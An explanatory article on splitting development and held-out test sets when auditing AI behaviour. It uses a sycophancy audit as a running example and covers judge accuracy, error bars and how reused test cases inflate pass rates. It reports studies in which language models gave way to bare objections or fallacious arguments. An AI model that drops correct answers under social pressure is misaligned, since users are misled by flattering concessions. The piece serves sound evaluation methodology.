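# Development sets and held-out test sets in the evaluation of AI behaviour

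## What are development and test sets in an audit of AI behaviour?

In an audit of AI behaviour, auditors try to find out how an AI system acts in a certain kind of situation by putting it through many cases of that situation and grading what it does. The system, called the *target*, is a language model together with the prompt and tools its operator has given it, since all of these shape its behaviour. Auditors usually work in a loop, running the cases, reading the failures, changing something and running the cases again, so the same cases can end up being used both to improve the behaviour and to measure it.

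Auditors divide the cases to keep those two jobs apart. A *development set* holds cases that they may read and rerun freely while making changes. A *held-out test set* holds cases that have not influenced any change or choice, and auditors use it for the final estimate of how the target behaves in situations nobody has examined. The terms come from machine learning, where researchers split their data similarly, though an audit has more parts than a model and an answer key.

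### An assistant and a user who objects

Take an assistant that has answered a question, after which the user objects. The audit asks whether the assistant rightly holds its answer or rightly changes it. In one scenario the user lists the prices of two phone contracts and asks which costs less over two years. The assistant correctly answers A. The user's objection then comes under one of four conditions:

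- a bare objection ("I don't think that's right");
- claimed expertise ("I sold these contracts for ten years, and it's B");
- a weak argument ("B has far more customers, so it must be cheaper");
- a sound argument ("My employer pays half of B", which makes B the cheaper one for this user).

Each condition has five paraphrases. A *cell*, the smallest unit of the audit, is one scenario run under one condition in one wording, together with its result. The 20 cells based on the same situation (4 conditions times 5 paraphrases) make up a *scenario family*, and with 50 families the audit has 1,000 cells.

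Published experiments give some support for this layout. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed an answer or an opinion on eight language models in 13 ways. The models gave way to plain repetition in 15.0% of conversations and to fallacious arguments in 12.9%. The difference between subjects was much larger, with the models giving way in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 77.0% of those about personal choices. An auditor therefore gains more from including many families than from including many kinds of pressure. Using a single objection per cell also misses little, since 84.0% of the concessions still in place at the end first appeared right after the first push.

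Wording also matters, though more subtly. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found that simply asserting a wrong answer was the most effective kind of pressure on almost every model, but the ranking of the least effective kinds changed when the researchers paraphrased them. An auditor who uses only one wording per condition could mistake a quirk of phrasing for an effect of the condition.

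The *criterion* is the behaviour that is wanted, and in this example it has two parts. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines both formally. A model's responses should have the same distribution with social pressure as without it, and they should differ when its evidence supports the opposite conclusion. A model that never changes its answer meets the first requirement but fails the second. Bare objections and claimed expertise test the first requirement, and sound arguments test the second. Weak arguments test whether the assistant can tell a real reason from something that only looks like one.

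Claimed expertise is the debatable case, because Mohsin and colleagues count it as pressure but a real specialist's disagreement is surely some evidence. Here the user gives no reason and nothing the assistant could check, so the assistant should keep its answer, perhaps while asking for the user's reason.

People have labelled the right behaviour in 100 cells of the development set. Eighty of these come from the first two conditions, where the label is nearly always "hold", and only 20 come from the two kinds of argument.

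### What the loop can change

In each round of the loop, the auditors write scenarios, run the target on them, grade the responses, read the failures, change something, and rerun. The grader is often a *judge*, a language model that grades responses by a written *rubric*. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that automates most of these steps. One language model writes scenarios from a description of the behaviour, another plays the user and any tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Before a large run, the researcher generates a small sample, checks whether it captures the intended behaviour, and adjusts the settings and prompts until it does.

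Auditors can change the target, the rubric or the scenarios, and they can fit any of these to the cells they happen to have.

The familiar changes are those made to the target, such as a new prompt, a different tool or more training. People no longer have to make these changes by hand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, with the aim of improving scores on several safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on a benchmark held out from that process and in multi-turn behavioural audits.

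Auditors develop the rubric in the same way. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly revised their judge's set-up after reading transcripts and finding faults in the grading. When they later compared the grades of about a dozen judge models with their own, two of Anthropic's Claude models performed best. They attribute this partly to having refined the prompts on those two models' mistakes.

Scenarios are easier to overlook. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first tried questions on seven aspects of a model's behaviour, then kept the two where harmful training had produced the clearest shifts. Because the first results had guided that choice, Kaplan wrote new questions for both. Acceptable answers had dropped by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run, and they dropped by 12 on the new questions about self-interest. The early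 estimate was rough (its interval ran from about 7 to 30 points), so the difference proves little by itself, but one should expect some shrinkage when a topic is chosen for its large effect.

It is better to change only one of these at a time, because an edit to the rubric can raise the pass rate even if the assistant's behaviour has not changed.

### Sets and the decisions they may inform

| Set | What its results may inform |
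|---|---|
| Training set | The model's weights, which a training algorithm adjusts to fit these cases |
| Development set | Any change to the target, the rubric or the scenarios; auditors may read every transcript |
| Selection set | The choice among finished candidates, such as three prompts that nobody will edit further |
| Held-out test set | The final estimate only, after all changes and choices |

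Which set a cell belongs to depends on how people have used it, not on the name of its folder. Once a cell's score, verdict or transcript has influenced a change or a choice, it is a *consulted cell*, and its result no longer gives a clean estimate for new cases. Gupta and colleagues graded 40 transcripts by hand only after they had finished setting up the judge, so those transcripts were a test set for that set-up. Anyone who then adopts the judge model that scores highest on these transcripts turns them into a selection set.

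METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, described an early version of the split between development and test sets in its guidelines for testing capabilities. Evaluators first work on a "dev suite" of tasks, where they classify the agent's failures and fix what they can, and then run the test tasks. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the fixes work only on the development tasks. In a study of its own improvements to agents, METR measured the gain on a miscellaneous set of new tasks, because its regular tasks had influenced the improvements.

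METR's guidelines allow one kind of repair at test time. Evaluators may fix a bug, such as one that cuts off the task instructions, and rerun the task. METR wanted to measure the most a model could do, and bugs hide ability. The same permission is riskier in an audit of behaviour, because someone has to decide which failures count as bugs, and that decision changes the pass rate. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

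The names of these sets vary in the wider literature. Machine learning textbooks usually call the selection set a "validation set", and many researchers call it a "development set" or "dev set". An auditor would use "development set" to mean cases that may be read and repaired. Some writers swap "validation" and "test", reasoning that validation of a finished product comes last. When an audit report mentions a validation set, it is safest to check what decisions the auditors made with it.

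### Two kinds of label

A *label* is a recorded human judgement, either of what the target should do in a cell or of one particular response. In the phone contract scenario, the first kind of label for a bare objection is "hold". The second kind might record that the assistant's third reply was acceptable. Yang and colleagues used both kinds. Questions with a known answer had a reference answer fixed in advance, and three annotators separately labelled a sample of the models' replies.

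Suppose the auditors rewrite the assistant's prompt. The label "hold" is still right because the question and the objection have not changed, so the auditors can immediately compare the new behaviour with it. The verdict, however, applies to the old reply, so if the new reply differs, somebody has to grade it.

Old verdicts are still useful only for checking the judge. A stored reply and its verdict remain a fair test item because the judge can regrade the same text under a new rubric. This check is limited, since a new prompt may produce kinds of replies that the judge handles badly. Kaplan found that the scoring model was particularly weak on replies that misunderstood the question, so a prompt that made such replies common would make the judge less accurate even if the judge itself had not changed. Rewriting a scenario can make both kinds of label wrong. For example, if the phone contract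 question gains a line about the employer's contribution, "hold" may no longer be right.

Labels are evidence of whether a reply meets the criterion, but they can be wrong. In the check by Yang and colleagues, the judges and the majority of the annotators disagreed on only two of 120 replies. Both replies said something like "it is your call, go ahead", which can be read as permission or as a recommendation. More annotators would not settle the disagreement, because somebody has to decide whether the criterion forbids giving permission.

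### Measuring the judge and the pass rate

Suppose people grade 50 of the assistant's responses, passing 40 and failing 10, and the judge then grades the same 50. It passes 38 of the 40 good responses and fails 6 of the 10 bad ones. Its *true positive rate*, the share of responses passed by people that it also passes, is 38/40, or 95%. Its *true negative rate*, the share of responses failed by people that it also fails, is 6/10, or 60%. Simple agreement is 44/50, or 88%, even though the judge passes four of the ten bad responses. *Trusting your judges*, a documentation page from the open-source software project Drupal, gives the extreme case of a judge that passes everything. On these 50 responses, that judge would agree with people 80% of the time and have a true negative rate of zero.

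*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two graders passed responses at their usual rates but independently of each other. People pass 80% of responses and the judge passes 84%, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, about 0.70, and kappa is 0.59. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

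Judges can be accurate. If a concession counts as a failed response, the judges in the study by Yang and colleagues flagged all 54 concessions that the annotators found and passed 64 of the other 66 replies. But those were replies on which two judge models already agreed. On 60 replies where the judges disagreed, the annotators also agreed less with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, compared with 0.79 over the whole sample. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two graders.

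A judge's errors also distort the pass rate. If the target truly behaves well in a share θ of cells, the judge will report on average

$$\theta \times \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

where TPR and TNR are the two rates above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7. It overstates the pass rate of any target below 75% and understates it above: a true 50% comes out as 60%, and a true 95% as 87%. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it grades the same model before and after a change, provided they stay the same. On this formula only part of the bias cancels. A real improvement of ten points would show up as six, so the direction of the change survives and its size does not.

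Pass rates also vary by chance. The *standard error* of a pass rate is roughly how far it would typically be from the true rate in a fresh sample of cells. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent cells, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A pass rate of 80% on 100 cells has a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 72% to 88%.

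Cells of one family are not independent. An assistant that can interpret the phone contracts will probably do well in many of the 20 cells about them. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between related questions. On a reading test with several questions per passage, it was about three times as large as the simple standard error. With 1,000 cells and a pass rate of 80%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If all 20 cells of a family always passed or failed together, the audit would effectively have 50 observations, and the standard error would be 5.7 points. In a real audit, the standard error lies between these two values, depending on how alike the cells of a family are.

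## Why does a result stop being a test once it has guided a change?

The standard error of a pass rate is valid only if the cells were not used to shape the assistant being tested. In an audit loop they usually were. The auditors may have tried several prompts and kept the best, rerun the cells until some prompt reached the required pass rate, or written the latest prompt after seeing how the previous one scored. All of these tend to push the reported pass rate above the rate on new cells. Statisticians have good corrections for choosing among candidates and for repeated testing, but these corrections fail when earlier results shape later candidates, which is the purpose of the loop.

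### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose the auditors write 20 prompts before running any of them, and each prompt would produce the right behaviour in 80% of all cells. They score every prompt on the 100 labelled cells and keep the one with the highest score. Assuming for simplicity that the cells are independent, each score has a standard error of 4 points, so most scores land between 76% and 84%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is 80 + 1.87 × 4, or about 87.5%. The chosen prompt scored well because it happened to suit these 100 cells, and its expected score on new cells is still 80%.

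Twenty prompts for one assistant are rarely independent, because they are often variants of one text and tend to fail on the same difficult cells. If their errors correlate at 0.5, half of the variance is common to all 20 and moves every score together. Only the other half separates the prompts, with a spread of 4 × √0.5, or 2.8 points, so the expected best score is about 85.3%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a general proof that similar candidates allow a tighter limit on overfitting to a shared test set.

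The prompt with the highest score is still the best guess, but it is a mistake to report that score as an estimate of future behaviour, because luck tends to inflate the winning score. The inflation shrinks when one prompt is truly far ahead of the others, since it would have won without luck.

### Testing many times

Auditors can mislead themselves even without ranking anything. Suppose they accept any prompt that scores at least 88%, which is two standard errors above the true rate of 80%. A single prompt will reach 88% by luck about 2% of the time. If they test 20 independent prompts, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 37%. The chance of a lucky result rises in a similar way when they test one prompt and then look for an improvement in 20 subsets of the cells.

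The usual correction rests on the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine learning competitions, state it for $k$ candidates that do not depend on the $n$ test cases. The chance that any measured score differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

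$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For one prompt tested on 100 cells, this formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the score is within 14 points of the truth. The margin grows to 18 points for 20 prompts and 23 points for 1,000. These margins are wider than an ordinary 95% interval because the formula assumes nothing about the true pass rate. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, uses the same reasoning.

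The guarantee covers all the candidates at once, so it also covers whichever one the auditors choose afterwards. One correction therefore accounts for both picking a winner and testing many times. It adds little to the margin, which depends on $k$ only through its logarithm.

### Letting later candidates depend on earlier results

The union bound starts from the fact that if a single candidate prompt stays fixed and someone draws 100 cells at random, the prompt's score on those cells will probably be close to its true score. Once the results on those cells have helped to write the prompt, the cells are no longer a random sample with respect to that prompt.

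*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how many averages, such as pass rates, an analyst can estimate correctly from $n$ random samples when the choice of each average may depend on earlier answers. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of averages, $m$, if the analyst chooses them all beforehand. It can grow in proportion to $m$ if the choices depend on earlier answers and the analyst reads the averages directly off the data.

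Blum and Hardt show how the damage arises with a construction that learns nothing about the task. A slight variant is the easiest to calculate:

1. Write $k$ random answer sheets, flipping a coin between "hold" and "change" for each of the $n$ labelled cells.
2. Submit every sheet and note its total score, nothing else.
3. Reverse each sheet that scored below half, so that a 46% becomes a 54%.
4. For each cell, take the answer that the majority of the sheets now give.

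After the reversals, the average sheet agrees with slightly more than half of the labels. The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, standard deviations. Each sheet is therefore right on a given cell with probability of about $1/2 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which for 100 cells is 54%. A vote among many sheets adds up these small advantages while their random errors partly cancel. The apparent accuracy of the vote is about

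$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With 100 sheets and 100 cells the result is about 79%. The true accuracy is 50%, because on any other cell the vote is still a vote among coin flips.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, and they prove that the apparent gain still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. In their simulation of the attack, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. A standard leaderboard greatly overstated the final sheet's accuracy, which stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000. The reversal step resembles an example in the appendix by Dwork and colleagues, where an analyst builds a linear model from the signs of many unrelated variables. The same factor of 0.8 appears there.

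The union bound also fails for the vote. An auditor who counted 101 submissions (the 100 random sheets and the vote) would claim with 95% confidence that every score was within about 20 points of its true value, but the vote's score is typically off by 29. One round of feedback is enough to cause this failure, since all 100 random sheets existed before anyone saw a score and only the vote depended on the results.

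Choosing the best of the random sheets does much less harm than the vote when there are many sheets. With 10 sheets, the best one scores about 58% and the vote about 60%. With 100, the figures are 63% and 79%, and with 1,000 they are 66% and 99%. The largest error for candidates fixed in advance grows roughly as $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$, but for candidates that depend on earlier scores it can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes the difference as an exponential loss in $k$. To keep the error constant, an auditor needs a number of cells that grows with $\ln k$ if the candidates are fixed, but with $k$ itself under the worst kind of feedback.

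Results with more than two possible labels are somewhat harder to overfit. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya, 2019) presents algorithms that, given $k$ scores on $n$ cells with $m$ possible labels, overfit by roughly the larger of $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ and $k/n$. With two labels and no more scores than cells, this is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

A correction for the number of tests fails because it counts only the prompts the auditors tested, and not those they might have written after different results. A total score on 100 cells has 101 possible values, so the auditors might write any of up to 101 different prompts next. Each of those could lead to 101 more. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, draws this as a tree in which every possible result starts a new branch. By the twentieth prompt there are $101^{19}$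 branches, about $10^{38}$, although the auditors have followed just one of them. A union bound over the whole tree is valid, but its margin of 68 points is too wide to be useful for a pass rate. In general, for $k$ prompts and $n$ cells, the bound grows as $\sqrt{k\ln(n+1)/n}$, so no strategy that uses only total scores can do much worse than the majority vote.

Auditors could avoid the tree by drawing fresh cells for every prompt. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the formulas. To measure 20 fixed prompts to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the auditors need about 335 cells. If they base each prompt on the previous result and draw a fresh set for each one, they need about 6,700 in total.

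In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into a simple vote. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets, so comparing them gave the analyst no warning. On a fresh set, the same classifier did no better than chance.

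That analyst used the held-out examples only to check each variable, which looks like good practice. A person does much the same thing when they check each sentence of a prompt against the test cells, keep the sentences that seem to help, and then score the finished prompt on the same cells.

### Why small changes overfit less

The tree suggests that auditors can limit the damage by limiting how many different changes the results could lead to. This number can be measured in bits, with one bit for each yes-or-no choice. Suppose that for any fixed prompt the chance of a misleading score is at most $\beta$. If the results could have led the auditors to at most $2^b$ different prompts, the chance of a misleading score for the prompt they ended up with is at most $2^b\beta$. This is the union bound again, now applied to all the prompts the auditors might have written. Dwork and colleagues call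 this a *description length* argument.

Solving for the margin with $n$ cells and a permitted failure rate of $\delta$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A change that takes few bits to state can overfit only a little, however cleverly the auditors chose it. On 100 cells, with 95% confidence, the margin is 14 points for a prompt that ignores the results and 15 points for a one-bit change, such as deciding whether to adopt a new prompt that somebody has already written. The margin rises to 23 points for a ten-bit change, such as choosing one of 1,024 possible edits, and to 60 points for a 100-bit change.

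Free text is much harder to limit in this way. A prompt consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 200 tokens takes about 3,300 bits to specify, and the formula gives a margin of about 340 percentage points. Such a bound is *vacuous*, since no pass rate can be wrong by more than 100 points. This does not mean that long prompts always overfit badly, because the formula counts every possible string of 200 tokens, and nearly all of these are gibberish that nobody would write.

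An *informative prior* deals with the gibberish. Before looking at the cells, one gives every prompt a probability, usually the probability that a language model would produce that text. The cost of a prompt is then the negative logarithm of its probability, so an obvious sentence costs little even if it is long. For a single prompt tested on $m$ examples, a standard bound of this type is

$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\text{prompt}) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

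The prior can depend on a description of the task or on other data, as long as it isn't fitted to the examples used to measure the error. Otherwise, a prompt fitted to the test cells could receive a small complexity penalty just because the prior was fitted to the same cells.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried a related bound on a task with 150 to 300 examples, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to recognise hate speech. An automatic optimiser searched for prompts. When it minimised the bound, using a prior that mentioned the task, it found "Is this hate speech?", which had a log-probability of −17. When it optimised only for accuracy, it found a long question about hatred towards groups that listed characteristics and included a condition about intent. That prompt's log-probability was −83.

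| | Error on the examples used for tuning | Error on test examples | Guaranteed upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, chosen for the bound | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Long prompt, chosen for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | None (the bound exceeds 100%) |

The long prompt did better on the examples that had guided it and worse on the others, as one would expect from overfitting. But the 95% confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so Madras and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. Even the better guaranteed bound on error is about four times the actual test error. The informative prior did tighten the bound, which was 88.2% when the optimiser aimed for the lowest bound with an empty prior, although part of that gap arose because the two prompts were tested on different numbers of examples. An auditor who wants to know the pass rate still needs unused cells.

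In a prompt audit, general instructions are easier to predict than special cases. "Keep your answer unless the user gives a reason that changes it" is a fairly predictable sentence for this assistant. A clause about employers who pay half of a phone bill is much harder to predict, and it most likely came from a transcript that somebody has read.

### What different forms of contact reveal

The argument about bits applies equally to the feedback. If the auditors saw only one pass or fail decision, the results could have led them to no more than two different prompts, even if both prompts are pages long. So the risk depends partly on what people see each time they use the cells:

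| What the auditors use | Most that one run on 100 cells can reveal | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail decision | 1 bit | Keep or drop a candidate |
| A total score | 6.7 bits (101 possible totals) | Rank candidates, or build the majority vote |
| A verdict for each cell | 100 bits | Work out every two-way label at once |
| Transcripts | Thousands of bits or more | See why a cell failed and write its details into the prompt |
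| Training on the cells | Their full contents, repeatedly | Adjust the model's weights to individual cells |

A verdict for each cell reveals much more about the correct answers than a total score does. With total scores, the random answer sheets needed 100 submissions to reach an apparent 79%. With verdicts, one submission gives enough information to reach 100%, because a developer can answer "hold" everywhere, see which cells are marked wrong, and change those.

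But small amounts of feedback add up. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) examines a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. A simulated attacker added variables one at a time and kept those that made the published score jump. With unlimited submissions, the attacker found ten variables that matched the leaderboard's answers, even though the answers had been shuffled and every match was due to chance. Twenty pass or fail decisions can likewise produce about a million different sequences of results, so mechanisms that permit safe reuse also limit how often auditors receive an informative answer.

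The table gives upper limits, and people often use much less. One auditor may read 100 transcripts and learn only that the assistant gives in whenever a user sounds annoyed. Another may see only total scores but use them to compare a thousand variants, and could easily overfit more. Reading transcripts is still riskier than seeing total scores, because transcripts contain details of particular cells and nobody can say afterwards which details influenced the new prompt.

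A result can guide a change even if someone only remembers it. Suppose an auditor reads a failed transcript about phone contracts in March and rewrites the prompt in June without reopening the file. If the memory affects the wording, the transcript has guided the change, and deleting the file would not undo that. Blum and Hardt's formal model covers this case because it allows each new candidate to be any function of the earlier candidates and their scores. Dwork and colleagues also include decisions by a human analyst, even when the rules behind them are not written down. Giving the prompt to a colleague who has never seen the cells helps only if the colleague hears nothing about them and starts from a version that the cells did not influence.

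### Do honest intentions prevent the problem?

The problem can affect an honest team that reads the failures, makes one sensible edit and tests it once, as well as people who attack leaderboards or try hundreds of variants. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that in scientific research a multiple comparisons problem can arise even when researchers perform a single analysis and stated their hypothesis in advance, because the details of the analysis often depend on the data. With different data, the same researchers would have made different choices, equally honestly. When a writer blamed the problem on unconscious fiddling with data and design, Gelman (2015) replied in *I fooled millions into thinking chocolate helps weight loss. Here's how* that it can arise with no fiddling at all.

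The same thing can easily happen in an audit. Suppose the 100 labelled cells cover ten topics, with ten cells each, and the assistant's true pass rate is 80% on every topic. Its replies vary from run to run, so each run is a new draw. By chance, the worst topic will score about 60% on average. The auditors add a sentence about that topic and run its ten cells again. Even if the sentence has no effect, the expected score is 80%, an apparent gain of about 20 points. If another topic had scored worst, they would have written a sentence about that one and seen a similar gain.

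In its account of the held-out set experiment, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses *Freedman's paradox* to show why data that guided a choice cannot also serve as an independent test of it. In the paradox, a statistician selects promising variables and then tests them on the same data. The usual significance level is not adjusted for the many other analyses the statistician could have chosen. This problem comes from the procedure, whatever the statistician's motives.

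Honesty affects the size of the problem. An auditor who makes a change for a reason that should hold in other situations carries over less information about the particular cells than one who keeps edits that happened to raise the score. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use held-out data only to check whether a new version is well above the previous best already limit the feedback much as a safer leaderboard would. That may be one reason measured distortions are often far smaller than the worst case. But an auditor cannot tell from the quality of a reason how much of a gain came from luck, since a lucky edit and a good one can raise the score on the same 100 cells by the same amount.

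## How much does reusing a test set distort results in practice?

Very large errors are possible in theory, but researchers who looked for them in image classification mostly found small ones. Much larger errors have appeared in more recent experiments, where language models rewrite prompts or code after reading the results of a few dozen cases. A behaviour audit probably has more in common with these recent experiments.

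### Old benchmarks held up well

One way to check whether reusing a test set has distorted results is to build a second test set the same way as the first and run the existing models on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to compare models. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

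*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of that drop to a difference between the old and new photographs. If overfitting through reuse had caused it, one would expect the most heavily tuned models to fall furthest and the ranking to change. Instead, the models kept their order, and each model's new accuracy was close to a linear function of its old one.

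In one study, researchers chose the training settings of eight image classifiers on separate validation data, then ran the classifiers on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images. Average accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 93.9% on images from the original collection. When they chose the settings on the test data instead, accuracy on the rebuilt set was 86.1%, so the choice of tuning data doesn't explain the fall of nearly eight points. However, the designs of the eight classifiers came from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so the designs themselves may still suit the original images better.

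Competitions on the website Kaggle provide another check. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but the final ranking is based on separate data. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two sets of scores in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and also found little overfitting.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania and colleagues, offers an explanation. Models built for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, and choosing among similar candidates causes less overfitting to the test set, as with the variants of one prompt in the previous section.

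How much the distortion matters also depends on the benchmark's purpose. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, introducing a book by Moritz Hardt, describes a benchmark as a contest in which researchers can do anything they like with the training set, and models are ranked on the test set. The ranking can stay the same even if every score is somewhat too high. Critics also complain, as Hardt (2025) reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that researchers may build models that exploit artefacts in the data, so the scores give a skewed picture of what the models can do. Rebuilding a test set does little to reveal this problem, because a new set made in the same way will probably contain the same artefacts.

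### Measuring the distortion directly

Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect of test set tuning under controlled conditions. They tuned *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how large a step the training algorithm takes. Each run had four steps:

1. Divide the data afresh into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings and train a model with each.
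3. Find the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy.
4. Compare the test accuracy of these two models.

They did 30 such runs for each of eight model designs on each of five datasets, training 36,000 models in total. The table gives the average gap on each dataset, along with the gap that luck alone would produce if all 30 models in a run were equally good and erred independently. By the reasoning of the previous section, the gap from luck is about 2.04 standard errors.

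| Dataset | Test examples | Average gap (points) | Gap from luck alone (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 48% |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 26% |

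The actual gaps are between a quarter and a half as large as they would be if all the candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. One reason is that some candidates were better than others. The same combination of settings was often best on both the development set and the test set, and in those cases tuning on the test set changed nothing.

The average gap was smaller than the *run-to-run* standard deviation for 20 of the 24 pairs of design and dataset in the main results, and for 15 of 16 further pairs. This standard deviation measures how much accuracy varied when the researchers repeated the procedure with new data splits, settings and random seeds. On three datasets, the eight designs ranked in the same order under both methods. On the other two, a single pair of adjacent designs swapped places, but the best design was still the same under both methods.

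Run-to-run variation is a lenient standard for judging the gap caused by tuning on the test set, though. The variation goes both ways and averages out over many runs, but the gap can never be negative, so averaging more runs doesn't remove it.

The stable rankings also depend on all developers tuning their models in the same way. On MRPC, the DeBERTa model scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.1% and ranked first. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison favours the model tuned on the test set.

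Their search was also mild because it drew settings at random and never used one result to choose what to try next. Witting, Yan and Viering (2026), in *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, compared search methods, most of which do use earlier results. Each method ran 200 trials on each of 51 prediction tasks, choosing from 3,623 configurations of 23 algorithms or, in a smaller experiment, from 201 configurations of one algorithm. The researchers used half of the data splits to guide the search and kept the other half for the final report.

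The measure was *regret*, the amount by which the chosen configuration falls short of the best one available. Regret was consistently somewhat lower on the validation data than on the test data, as expected with some overfitting, but the two declined together. No method overfitted enough to make stopping early worthwhile.

This is useful evidence that feedback from earlier results need not do much harm. It isn't fully independent of the other study, because Viering worked on both. The searches also had to choose from a fixed list. Picking one of 3,623 configurations takes fewer than 12 bits, and a union bound over the whole list holds however the search chose among them. That bound doesn't apply to someone who writes a new prompt after each result, because they aren't choosing from a fixed list.

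### When language models rewrite the prompts

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gives a small example involving prompts. Three copies of the language model GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether evidence supported a claim. An automatic optimiser rewrote their prompts based on the panel's failures, using 24 development examples and another 30 to select among rewrites. Ji then tested the resulting prompts on 120 held-out examples.

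| Prompts | Development examples correct | Held-out examples correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 64 of 120 (53.33%) |
| Rewritten, starting with the skeptic | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 71 of 120 (59.17%) |
| Rewritten, starting with the domain expert | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 61 of 120 (50.83%) |

The two rewrites tie on the development examples but differ by 8.34 points on the held-out ones, where one beats the original and the other does worse. Ji calls this severe overfitting, which seems too strong. The original prompts, which nobody had tuned, also scored nine points lower on the held-out examples, so much of the drop has another cause, possibly that the development examples were easier.

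The held-out results are noisy as well. Repeated runs of the original panel varied by about 3.3 points. The better rewrite's gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested, although a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain of 5 points. The 24 examples were probably too few to tell a promising rewrite from a useless one, because the standard error at a pass rate of two thirds is about 10 points and each rewrite had passed only one more example.

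*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied larger changes. A *harness*, or scaffold, is everything around a model except its weights: its prompts, tools and memory, and the code that decides when to call it. A language model called the *proposer* repeatedly rewrote a model's harness after seeing how the model did on a *search set*, which is another name for a development set. Ding and colleagues applied three such systems to 11 models, using research-level mathematics questions, household chores in a text-based simulator, software repair and a test of creative association. The search sets had between 35 and 120 cases.

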